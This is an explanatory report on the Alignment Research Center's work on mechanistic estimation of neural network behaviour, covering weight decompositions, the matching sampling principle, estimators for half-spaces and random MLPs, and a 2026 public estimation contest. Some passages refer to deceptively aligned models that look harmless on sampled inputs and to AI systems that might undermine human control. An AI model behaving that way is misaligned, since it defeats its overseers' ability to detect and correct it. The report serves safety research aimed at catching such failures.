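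The pieces do not fully account for the model's behaviour. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only those with g above zero, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The adversarial search, which looked for a harmful way to scale down the supposedly unimportant pieces, did more damage. The researchers measured this damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. They do not know how much of this matters, since a decomposition that withstood every such attack might have to include a lot of irrelevant noise.

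The decomposition also leaves out how the pieces combine in a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The researchers drew graphs of which pieces influence which others, but nobody can compute the model's output from such a graph without the model itself. This is a serious gap for estimating averages, because the nonlinear functions make averages hard to compute. Like circuit tracing, VPD learns from ordinary text, so it would probably miss a mechanism that the text never triggers.

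Scaling up has been difficult. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD on single matrices from two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They showed a language model four examples that activate a piece and one that activates a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The language model succeeded 20% and 22% of the time on VPD's pieces, and 62% and 57% of the time on pieces from their own method, ASPD.

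ASPD ties each piece of a weight matrix to a feature of the model's recorded activity and trains the pieces to reproduce that matrix's output, whereas VPD relies on changes in the model's final output. Cao and colleagues used ASPD to decompose all 72 main weight matrices of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), but only one matrix each in Gemma and Qwen. They dropped VPD's requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects on their scores. ASPD's pieces are easier to label than VPD's, but it is less clear that explanations of separate inputs would fit together into an explanation of the whole network.

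### Why the Center gave up on proof

The Center sees compact proofs as a useful starting point, but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks in the long run. A proof has to cover every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, and a large network would have an enormous number of them.

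Often the errors stay small only because they are unrelated, which is very hard to prove. Mathematicians expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros, since nobody has found a reason for any digit to be more common than the others, but they have no proof and nobody is close to one. The Center expects many facts about neural networks to be similarly true for no reason that could be used in a proof.

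An estimator's output is therefore based on the assumption, made without proof, that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. The estimate is revised when more structure is found. The Center notes that interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they find weights connecting a neuron that detects curves to a similar neuron in a later layer, they conclude that the first helps to activate the second. To prove this, they would have to rule out any other neuron that cancels the effect, but in practice they assume there is none until somebody finds one.

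This can give useful information about networks that are far too large for proofs, but without a guarantee. A proof that a network is at least 70% accurate rules out any lower accuracy, while an estimate of 99% can be too high or too low. A weak proof is also easy to recognise because its bound is poor, whereas a bad estimate can look exactly like a good one. Anyone can check a proof without knowing how it was found, but an estimate is only as reliable as the search for structure behind it. The Center hopes that a thorough enough search can take the place of a guarantee, and has proposed surprise accounting, a way of scoring explanations, to help judge when a search has gone far enough.

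Structure that nobody has found is the worrying case for safety. In the earlier example of three unlikely conditions, a proof would have to rule out a hidden common cause before multiplying the probabilities, whereas an estimator would multiply them immediately and correct the result only after something revealed the cause.

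## Stating the estimation problem

An estimate without a proof needs another standard of accuracy. The matching sampling principle sets that standard as the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computation. *Competing with sampling* states the principle as a list of requirements, first in a version that fails and then in one that the Center is willing to defend.

### Time and error limits

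The architecture, M, is the network's design, including the number and width of its layers, and θ is the list of its weights. Together they define a function that takes an input x and returns a number. In the principle, x is a string of n bits, and all 2ⁿ strings are equally likely. This still allows for structured inputs, because the first part of M could be a program that turns random bits into, say, pictures of animals. The last part of M could be a catastrophe detector.

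Let μ be the average output and σ² its variance. An estimator G has to estimate μ from the weights θ, an explanation π and a tolerance ε, a positive number that sets how accurate the estimate must be. The first version of the principle claims that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has a short explanation π, such that for every ε:

- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network;
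- (G(θ, π, ε) − μ)² ≤ ε²σ²;
- G is mechanistic.

The first two requirements match what sampling achieves, since N runs give a mean squared error of σ²/N, and N here is 1/ε². For the small network in the first section, setting ε to 0.01 allows an estimator as much time as 10,000 runs take and an error of 0.0036. The time limit ignores constant factors, so an estimator that always takes three times as long as sampling would still meet it.

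"Short" means that the length of π is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. The Center wants to learn π alongside the weights during training, which would be too slow if π were much longer than θ. It also thinks a longer explanation should never be necessary, because it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have structure that takes much longer to describe than the object itself.

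### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

This version fails because π can be the answer itself. For the small network, π could be the number 0.1784, and G could output it. That would meet both limits without describing anything about the network.

The Center solves this by giving the network a second input, c, called the context. The explanation must be fixed before c is drawn at random, and G then has to estimate the average output over x for that particular c. If we treat x₁ as the context in the small network, the average output over x₂ is 0 when x₁ is −1 and about 0.453 when x₁ is 1, so a single number is no longer enough. A table listing the answer for every context would need about 10³⁰ entries if c has 100 bits, far more than the length limit allows.

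If μ(c) and σ²(c) are the mean and variance of the output for a given context, the new error limit is

average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))² ≤ ε² × average over c of σ²(c)

The limit applies to the average over contexts because accuracy for every c would be too strong a requirement. The context could be a complicated program that M runs on x, and π can't explain that program because π doesn't depend on c. But averaging allows G to do worse than sampling in some contexts if it does better in others. A large error in one context in a million may hardly affect the average.

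What needs explaining depends on which parts of the problem belong to θ and which to c. In the problem that Wu and colleagues solved, all the weights are random, so they make up the context c. There is no θ, so G can work without an explanation. The Center has also worked on networks with one hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. In that case, c is the random first-layer weights and θ is the trained weights, so π describes only the trained weights.

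The principle does not require G to check that π is true. Suppose that each choice of weights produces effectively a random function, and someone picks the weights whose average output is furthest from one half. No structure explains that average, so the only explanation is that someone chose the weights this way, and G has to use it without checking it. According to the Center, an estimator without this information would take longer by a factor of the length of θ, which is a billion for a network with a billion weights.

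The repaired principle is also only a claim that a suitable π exists, with no method for finding one. In a further version, an algorithm builds π while the network trains.

### What counts as mechanistic

Ordinary sampling already meets the time and error limits on average, so the conjecture depends on the word "mechanistic", which still has no formal definition. Roughly, G must derive its estimate from the structure of the computation, without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones.

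In the earlier example, all 100 checked inputs gave an output of 1, but the mechanistic estimate was only 100/2ⁿ for inputs of n = 20 bits because it started from 0. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Gabriel Wu, 2025), a thesis based mostly on work at the Center, starts instead from an even chance of 0 or 1. The estimate is then (100 + ½(2ⁿ − 100))/2ⁿ, or about 0.50005 for 20 bits. With either starting point, each checked input changes the estimate by at most 1/2ⁿ.

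*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of estimating what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so 10 = 2 × 5 scores +1 and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1. If S is the average score, the fraction is (1 + S)/2.

Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, which add up to 40. Sampling divides this sum by 1,000 and estimates S as 0.04. A mechanistic estimator can start from the presumption that the two scores are equally common and that each number's score is independent of the others. It then estimates 0 for every unchecked number, so it divides the same sum by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000004. In general, after m checks, sampling divides the sum by m, while the mechanistic estimator still divides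 it by 2³⁰.

If the scores do behave like independent coin flips, S will typically be about 0.00003 away from zero, so the mechanistic estimate will be wrong by about that much. Sampling with 1,000 checks is typically wrong by about 0.03, a thousand times more.

*A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that the mechanistic estimate can be terrible if the presumptions are wrong. For example, if every score were +1, S would be 1, but the estimate after 1,000 checks would still be about 0.000001. Mathematicians have proved that the average is close to zero, but not that the scores are independent. If the scores weren't independent, the Center would again expect there to be a reason that π could include.

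The 1,000 numbers can be the first thousand or a random thousand, because the choice only determines which numbers to check, and each result still counts only for the number it came from. Sampling breaks the rule later, when it divides by 1,000 and so applies the results to unchecked numbers.

Removing the randomness would not make sampling mechanistic. Gabriel Wu considers a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random string, called a seed, into a long one that no fast test can distinguish from a truly random string. One could run a sampling algorithm on the generator's output for every possible seed and average the results. This procedure would be deterministic, but it would still generalise from the inputs it was run on to the rest.

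The same rule applies inside the network. If a neuron in layer 6 and another in layer 8 rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator can't assume that they do so on other inputs. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, this holds even if the samples come from a description of layer 4 that the estimator derived mechanistically. The rule is this strict because the parts of a deceptively aligned model could look as harmless on sampled inputs as its final outputs do.

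The Center allows sampling to learn what the inputs are like. Nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice, so someone has to collect examples. The Center considers this safe because, unless someone has poisoned the data, nothing has shaped the inputs to fool the model's developers, as training might have shaped the model.

Some cases are less clear. One way of estimating a network's average output requires the covariance of pairs of neurons after a ReLU. Computing this covariance involves an integral with no exact formula, so software approximates it numerically, sometimes by random sampling. Gabriel Wu thinks the approximation makes the estimate slightly less deductive but is acceptable, since a two-dimensional problem is small enough to explore thoroughly. The rule about samples from layer 4, read literally, would not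 allow the sampled version.

### A circuit that depends on 10 of its 100 input bits

*Competing with sampling* illustrates why a mechanistic estimator should be able to keep up with sampling, using a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A rough calculation gives an estimate of 0.5 for the average output, but the true average is about 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs, which give a standard error of 0.005. If all 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were independent coin flips, a gap of 0.01 would essentially never occur, so the circuit must have some structure that accounts for it.

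Different parts of the circuit may use the same inputs. A circuit that computes "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" has two brackets, each true a quarter of the time. Multiplying their probabilities gives 1/16, but the correct answer is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both. Once π includes the shared input, G can correct the estimate without running the circuit.

Another possibility is that only the first 10 bits affect the output. There are then 1,024 cases, and 502 of them might give an output of 1. This is unremarkable, since the number of heads in 1,024 coin flips typically differs from 512 by about 16. The explanation should include the fact that only 10 bits matter, but not the count of 502, because there is no reason for that number. G has to run the cases to find it.

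With only enough time for 512 runs, G can check 512 different cases and count each of the other 512 as one half. If it finds 250 ones, its estimate is (250 + 256)/1,024, or about 0.494. Sampling runs the circuit on 512 random inputs, repeating some of the 1,024 cases and missing others. The table gives the typical error of each method, averaged over circuits of this kind whose 1,024 outputs were set by coin flips.

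| Runs | Sampling | Mechanistic estimate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 512 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 | 0.016 | 0 |

With 16 runs, the mechanistic estimate is far better than sampling because its starting guess of one half is already close. With 1,024 runs, it is exact. With 512 runs, its squared error is a quarter of sampling's, only a constant-factor improvement. Knowing more about the structure would not help, because the unchecked outputs have no pattern.

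The Center expects many problems to have a middle range like this, where the available runs cover a substantial part, but not all, of the unstructured randomness, so in general it asks an estimator only to match sampling. It expects an estimator that matches sampling everywhere to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but the principle does not guarantee this.

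Matching the accuracy of sampling is too weak a requirement for rare failures. Suppose a failure occurs once in a billion inputs and there is time for a million runs. The principle then allows an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. An estimator that always returned zero would satisfy it, with an error of 10⁻⁹. The safety applications therefore depend on outperforming sampling in structured cases.

### Whether anything could refute the principle

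One objection is that the conjecture contains an undefined word, so no failure could refute it. *Competing with sampling* argues that if G still does worse than sampling after reading π, then π cannot have fully explained the structure. On this reasoning, no failed estimator would count against the principle, because there might always be a better explanation or a better estimator.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes work on several problems of this kind, with random parameters and no θ, so no explanation is needed. One is to estimate the probability that a random point lies on the chosen side of each of k random planes through the origin. Another is to estimate how many assignments satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. On both, the Center's methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

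Mechanistic estimators are further behind sampling on the permanent of a random table of zeros and ones, which is the number of ways to choose 1s so that each row and each column contains exactly one chosen entry. The gap might mean that the principle is false or that nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Proving that no mechanistic estimator can match sampling on permanents would first require a definition of "mechanistic".

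Success is easier to judge. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues for wide random MLPs does not run any inputs through the network, so it is hard to argue that it is really a form of sampling. Hilton said in his 2025 talk that the Center's researchers can classify most methods with some confidence and that few edge cases remain, though they cannot yet give outsiders a definition to check.

*Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, an informal note on the Center's work, suggests judging borderline methods by whether they are useful for the tasks the Center cares about. This test may help researchers decide what to pursue. If it were part of the definition of "mechanistic", a method would count as mechanistic partly because it worked, which would make the principle even harder to refute.

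For now, the matching sampling principle works better as a research target than as a testable hypothesis. Researchers can solve individual cases, but no single failure can refute the general claim. The stronger conjecture about cumulative error could be stated without the word "mechanistic", and it turned out to be false. Evidence against the matching sampling principle would have to be less direct, such as a long run of failures on simple problems. *A Mike's-Eye View* accepts this kind of evidence for one part of the agenda, saying that continued failure to find good toy examples of how to describe structure would be "a huge red flag".

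### Competing with cleverer samplers

The principle uses the simplest kind of sampling, and other kinds can be far more efficient. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the event of interest is more common, and then weights the results to correct for the change. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, and we find a distribution that makes it happen half the time without favouring some of its cases over others. About 10,000 runs then estimate the original probability to within 1%. Ordinary sampling needs about 10 billion, so an estimator that only matched it would be no use here.

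When a reader raised this point in the comments on *Competing with sampling*, Eric Neyman of the Center replied that he and his colleagues believe a mechanistic estimator can beat every sampling method, however sophisticated. Sophisticated samplers do better than simple ones by exploiting structure in the problem, which a mechanistic estimator could also exploit.

Neyman also argued that this almost follows from the principle. Any sampler that gives the right answer on average, however clever, can be treated as a new architecture, M′, whose input is the sampler's random bits and whose output is its estimate. The average output of M′ is then the quantity we wanted to estimate, and the variance of that output is the sampler's mean squared error. With ε set to 1, the principle gives a mechanistic estimator for M′ that takes about as long as one run of the sampler and has no more error.

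He said "almost" because the principle allows a different estimator for each architecture. Every clever sampler counts as a new architecture, and so does the same sampler with more runs, so the argument may produce a separate estimator for each rather than one method that works for all. The argument also depends on the principle, which remains a conjecture. Hilton agrees that the strongest forms of the conjecture have to cover every sampling method, but says the Center has not demonstrated this for realistic transformers. In its experiments on small transformers, importance sampling did better than the white-box methods.

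The principle covers any computation that can be written as an architecture, including a universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. Here θ is a program, c and x are its inputs, and the machine stops the program after a million steps. The principle implies that one estimator can handle every such program, given an explanation of each. Solving this case would solve all the others, since any network can be rewritten as a program only slightly longer than its list of weights. In a variant with no explanations, the program is random and takes the place of c. Most random programs have no interesting structure, but the estimates would still have to converge to the right answer for every program as the time limit grew. The Center calls this claim arguably bold, and expects that such an estimator would have to search for structure on its own.

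## Starting from independence and adding corrections

The Center's estimators start by treating quantities as independent, as mathematicians do when they lack a proof, and correct the estimate when someone finds a connection between them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu, in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), write the default as E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y], where E means the average. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the idea in almost this form in 2012. In his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman lists arguments of this kind about Fermat's last theorem and Conway's Game of Life, but finds little earlier work on the rules that govern them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu ask whether an algorithm could follow such rules, accepting good arguments without accepting spurious ones.

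### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but we can estimate how many there are below a million. A number close to x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up over the numbers up to a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

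The two events are connected. If x is odd then so is x + 2, so both are odd half the time, rather than the quarter of the time that independence would give. Correcting for this doubles the estimate. The chance that neither number is a multiple of 3 is 1/3, whereas independence gives 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so this correction lowers the estimate by a quarter. Each larger prime lowers it a little more. Together the corrections raise the first estimate by about 32%, to 8,250 pairs, compared with a true count of 8,169.

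Overlooking a connection can ruin an estimate. The only pair of primes of the form x and x + 1 is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Yet assuming independence again predicts about 6,250 such pairs below a million, and infinitely many in all with probability 1. As Christiano and colleagues point out, that probability accounted only for bad luck in how the primes fall, not for the possibility that someone had overlooked a connection.

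Some connections are much harder to see. The same reasoning predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ has about three solutions in positive whole numbers with a and b up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and careful work shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

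### What a general estimator should do

A program that checks proofs takes a statement and a proposed proof, and gives no verdict if the proof fails. Christiano and colleagues want a "heuristic estimator", which takes a quantity and any number of arguments and always returns a best guess. They ask it to meet six requirements:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
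- Anyone who can prove that X is at least zero can supply an argument that keeps the estimate at or above zero, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

They knew of no estimator that met all six. For example, a simple estimator that returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds fails. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four estimates should add up to 1. The midpoint rule estimates each product as ½, for a total of 2. Estimating A and B as ½ and presuming independence gives ¼ for each product, for a total of 1.

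The list does not require each valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum starts at 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the correct proof has moved the estimate further from the true sum. Someone who chose true arguments selectively could usually mislead the estimator. Christiano and colleagues therefore add the goal that a good informal argument should have a formal version strong enough to keep the estimate near the right value even alongside misleading arguments.

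Combining arguments is difficult even when nobody is trying to mislead. In one of the paper's examples, towns are connected by one-way roads, each with a weight, and the task is to estimate the total weight of all round trips that visit every town once. A trip's weight is the product of its roads' weights. A first estimate, S₀, uses only the average road weight. Considering the roads leaving each town gives an improved estimate, S_out, and considering the roads entering each town gives another, S_in. These two can differ widely. If the two improvements are independent, applying both to S₀ gives S_in × S_out / S₀.

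This combined estimate was better than either improvement alone on many kinds of map, but worse than S₀ where a few roads had enormous weights. Both improvements are based on drawing roads at random in proportion to weight. They are not independent, because drawing the same heavy road twice makes a trip invalid under both. A further correction for repeated roads typically made the estimate significantly better.

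A follow-up paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), looks for a counterpart to a law of ordinary probability. Under that law, today's estimate equals the average of the estimates that further information could lead to.

### The overlap of two half-spaces

For two half-spaces, we can calculate the corrections and check them against an exact answer. A flat surface through the origin divides space into two half-spaces. The normal of a half-space is the arrow v of length one that points into it at right angles to the surface. The half-space consists of the points x whose dot product with v (the sum of the products of matching entries) is at least zero. It contains half of all random points, so if two half-spaces were independent, they would share a quarter of them. This is right if their normals are at right angles, which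 means the dot product of the normals is 0.

Now suppose that the dot product of the normals is 0.3, so the half-spaces lean the same way and overlap more. Let h be 1 inside a half-space and 0 outside, and let z = v·x. If the entries of x are independent standard Gaussians, so is z. The straight line that best fits h, in mean squared error, is

½ + z/√(2π)

Its slope, about 0.399, is the average of h·z. To estimate the overlap, multiply the lines for the two half-spaces and take the average. The constants contribute ¼. The terms with a single z average to zero, and the average of z₁z₂ is the dot product of the normals. The estimate is therefore

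1/4 + 0.3/(2π) = 0.2977

The exact value comes from the angle between the normals, which is about 72.5°. The overlap is a wedge of 180° − 72.5° = 107.5°, or 0.2985 of a full turn. For any dot product ρ, which is 0.3 here, the exact value is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). The first correction removes more than 98% of the error from assuming independence. Sampling would need roughly 375,000 random points to bring its typical error down to the size of the remaining error.

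Fitting a cubic to h instead of a line adds the next term, 0.3³/(12π), and reduces the error to about 0.00003. The terms shrink this quickly because 0.3 is small. In the small network from the first section, the weights for z₁ and z₂ have a dot product of 0.6. The first correction then gives a probability of 0.3455 that both are positive. The true value is 0.3524, so the error is about nine times as large as the first correction's error at 0.3.

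### Many random half-spaces

The Center's first problem under its new standard was to estimate the fraction of points that lie in all of k random half-spaces in n dimensions. The same calculation gives the probability that every output of a one-layer ReLU network is zero. Treating the half-spaces as independent gives 1/2ᵏ, but when there are many half-spaces, the estimate has to account for many small dependencies between them.

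Gunluk (2026) notes in *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* that finding the exact volume of a cube cut by a single half-space is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula. The paper gives an algorithm that approximates the volume to any chosen relative accuracy without sampling, for a fixed number of constraints of certain types. The Center's algorithm takes any number of half-spaces, but only has to be accurate on average over random ones.

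According to the Alignment Research Center, it works as follows:

1. Start with the constant polynomial 1.
2. Multiply it by h for the first half-space, and replace the result with the best-fitting polynomial of degree d or less.
3. Do the same for each of the other half-spaces in turn.
4. Return the average of the final polynomial.

The degree d is the largest whole number with nᵈ ≤ N, where N = 1/ε² is again the number of samples to match. In 100 dimensions, d is 2 when matching 10,000 samples and 3 when matching a million.

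Degree 1 is enough to show the steps for three half-spaces whose normals have pairwise dot products of 0.3. After the first half-space, the polynomial is 0.5 + 0.399·z₁. After the second, it is 0.2977 + 0.199·(z₁ + z₂), where the constant is the earlier estimate for two half-spaces. Multiplying by the third and averaging gives 0.1966. The exact answer is 0.1977, and assuming independence would give 0.125.

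Fitting a new polynomial at each step discards information, such as any term in z₁z₂ when d is 1. A discarded term matters only to the extent that later half-spaces overlap with it. Those half-spaces are random and favour no direction, so their overlap is spread evenly over all terms of a given degree. There are on the order of nᵈ⁺¹ terms of degree d + 1, so each gets a share of about 1/nᵈ⁺¹, measured as a squared error. This share is smaller than 1/N because d is the largest degree for which nᵈ does not exceed N. Sampling's squared error also falls in proportion to 1/N, so this choice of d can match sampling's error.

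The estimator also has to be fast. A polynomial of this size has up to about N coefficients, which are fitted by regression. If the terms are ordinary powers of x, the best coefficient for one term can depend on which others are included. For example, x² has an average of 1, so including it changes the best value for the constant. Accounting for all these dependencies takes an N × N table, which has a hundred million entries when N = 10,000, while the computation needed for sampling grows only in proportion to N.

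Hermite polynomials avoid this. In one variable, the first few are 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. For Gaussian inputs, the product of any two different ones averages to zero, so one can find each coefficient without adjusting the others. With them, the Center's researchers reduced the running time to about k·N·(log N)². Sampling takes about k·n·N, since each sample requires k dot products of n numbers. The algorithm is therefore fast enough unless the required accuracy is so high that 1/ε exceeds roughly 2^√n.

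The Center said in November 2025 that this algorithm competes with sampling in theory and in practice. In May 2026 it released the internal notes containing the mathematics and claimed, more cautiously, that the algorithm roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors. The posts give no measured errors for half-spaces, so the mathematical argument is better documented than the practical advantage.

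### Logical formulas and permanents

The Alignment Research Center applies the same approach to other averages of products in which each factor is random. It calls such methods deduction–projection estimators, because they alternate between carrying out one step of a calculation and simplifying the result. (Its algorithm for MLPs has the same form.)

In a random 3-SAT formula, each clause rules out one-eighth of the assignments of true and false. If the clauses were independent, a fraction (7/8)ᵏ of assignments would satisfy all k of them. For two clauses this is 49/64, or about 0.766. If the clauses share one variable and both are satisfied when it is true, the actual fraction is 0.781, because they tend to fail together. If one is satisfied when it is true and the other when it is false, they can never fail together, and the fraction is 0.75. As with half-spaces, the correction to the independence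 estimate can be positive or negative, depending on how the parts are related.

What the estimator should keep at each step depends on what the remaining factors are likely to look like. Symmetry makes this manageable. Rotating a set of random half-spaces gives an equally likely set, and renaming the variables in a random formula, or swapping true and false for one of them, gives an equally likely formula. Wilson Wu of the Center developed a general framework for products with enough symmetry, which covers both problems. His colleague Mike Winer found another algorithm for 3-SAT, based on simulating random walks. It needs less randomness, since only the signs of the coefficients that describe each clause have to be random, not their sizes.

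The Center's November 2025 post also listed the permanent of a random table of +1s and −1s as solved. Each way of choosing one entry from every row and column gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. The Center later recognised that matching sampling here is trivial. Any two of the products are uncorrelated over random tables, because each contains entries that the other lacks. For a 10 × 10 table, the average of the 3,628,800 products is typically about 0.0005 away from zero. Answering zero is therefore far more accurate than averaging 1,000 randomly chosen products, which has a typical error of about 0.03.

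The permanent is harder to estimate for tables of zeros and ones. A product is 1 only if all its entries are 1, so products that share entries tend to be 1 together, and a single row of zeros makes the whole permanent zero. The Center has not yet matched sampling on this problem, which has a symmetry that doesn't quite fit Wilson Wu's framework.

### Half-spaces that are not fully random

The half-space algorithm relies on the normals being equally likely to point in every direction. The Center has also considered normals drawn from other Gaussian distributions, in which some directions are more common. It believes it has solved all but some details of the case where the distribution is the same in all directions except along its mean. It has no solution for a general covariance, where the normals can cluster along many directions by different amounts.

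The case of learned half-spaces is also unsolved. If training sets the normals to reduce some loss, the later half-spaces may line up with exactly the terms that the algorithm discarded earlier. The Alignment Research Center does not know whether an estimator would need an explanation built up during training, or whether the problem is simple enough to solve without one. It acknowledges in *A Mike's-Eye View* that its researchers do not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use a description of learned structure.

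## Measuring an estimator against sampling

Cumulant propagation, the Center's algorithm for random MLPs, describes the values in each layer by their cumulants, which are summary numbers of a distribution. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance or covariance, and higher ones measure departures from a Gaussian. The algorithm computes approximate cumulants of each layer's values from those of the layer before, up to a chosen order K, and the means it reaches at the output are its estimate. Researchers test whether it beats sampling by choosing some networks, obtaining the right answers, and comparing the two methods' errors when both use the same amount of compute.

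### Error and cost

No formula gives the exact expected output of these networks, so Wu and colleagues had to use sampling to estimate the reference values too. They ran each network on 2³⁴ random inputs (about 17 billion), far more than any method in the comparison could use.

They then divided each method's mean squared error by σ², the variance of a single output. Averaging N samples gives a mean squared error of σ²/N, so sampling scores exactly 1/N for any network, and we can express another method's accuracy as the number of samples that would get the same score. In the small network from the first section, σ² is about 0.13. An estimate that is off by 0.0036 has a squared error of 0.000013. Dividing by 0.13 gives 0.0001, the score of 10,000 samples. The reference answers have a score of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, so the comparison only works for methods whose score is well above that.

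Computation here means the number of FLOPs. With sampling, ten times the computation gives a tenth of the error. Suppose an estimator uses as much computation as 1,000 samples and has an error of 1/100,000. Sampling with the same computation has an error of 1/1,000, which is 100 times larger, and it would need 100 times the computation to match the estimator's accuracy. The estimator's gain over sampling is therefore 100, whether measured by error or by computation.

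### Networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers

Wu and colleagues tested orders 1 to 4 on random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They varied the depth by stopping the same network after different numbers of layers. They averaged the errors over all outputs and five random sets of weights.

The most efficient versions of the algorithm, which the paper calls factorized, store the higher cumulants in a compressed form and give the same answers with less computation. At width 256, they beat sampling by about 1,000-fold with 2 hidden layers and by 10- to 100-fold with 4 hidden layers. With 8 hidden layers, the order-4 versions did worse than sampling.

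With 4 hidden layers, the error of the order-K estimate fell roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ once the width n was large enough. At order 3, doubling the width of a wide enough network cuts the error to about an eighth. On narrow networks, a higher order could make the estimate worse.

The algorithm becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the normalised error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and the constant depends only on K. If this bound is close to the real error, a network twice as deep has to be about twice as wide for the algorithm to be as accurate. They don't know whether it is possible to match sampling on random networks as the depth grows without limit.

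They also tested the algorithm without two refinements. The first, which they call power cumulants, separately handles terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. The covariance of two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so the terms that the algorithm drops become smaller as the network gets wider. A neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, doesn't shrink like this. The second refinement tracks one extra number when the order is odd (at order 1, the sum of all the variances). Without the two refinements, the error levelled off as width increased, and the algorithm no longer matched sampling on wide networks.

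Quasi-Monte Carlo methods are an alternative to ordinary sampling that replaces random inputs with a sequence that covers the space more evenly. Wu and colleagues found that a standard one, the scrambled Sobol sequence, gave a gain of between 1 and 10, significantly less than the gain from cumulant propagation. Their algorithm gave similar results when they replaced ReLU with GELU or tanh, two other common activation functions.

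The gains in practice are smaller than the gains in FLOPs. Some steps that account for few of the FLOPs take up most of the running time, though Wu and colleagues expect that better programming could fix this. Their code also repeats calculations that the symmetry of the cumulants makes unnecessary. The reported FLOP counts leave out these repeats, so they describe a more efficient implementation than the one Wu and colleagues wrote.

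### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In late May 2026, the Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests, invited the public to find better algorithms for random networks. The long-term aim, as stated in the Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, is to answer questions such as whether an AI system would undermine human control in unusual situations, but the contest deals with a much simpler problem. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers believed the Center's methods, which break down as networks get deeper, could be significantly improved.

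Contestants write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and returns each neuron's average value over Gaussian inputs. Only the last layer counts towards the score. The program can use any method, including sampling, and contestants can use AI to write it. A library called flopscope counts the FLOPs, and a program that exceeds its budget on a network is scored as if it had predicted all zeros for that network.

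The score is the mean squared error on the last layer multiplied by the fraction of the budget used, so lower scores are better. Any fraction below a tenth is counted as a tenth (a half in one version of the contest page). Above that minimum, ordinary sampling gets the same score however much of the budget it uses, because halving the number of samples doubles the error. Dividing sampling's score by another method's score therefore shows how many times smaller that method's error is when both use the same amount of the budget.

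The contest had three rounds, each with networks of a different shape. In every round, the budget was enough to run a network on about 65,000 inputs.

| Round | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | FLOPs per network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

The warm-up ran from 28 May to 17 June, mainly to test the grading system. The best entries appeared to combine variants of third-order propagation with small learned networks that took the estimated cumulants as inputs.

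AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced that Phase 1 had opened on 18 June with $50,000 in prizes and networks four times as deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers had expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

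### Why propagation failed at 32 layers

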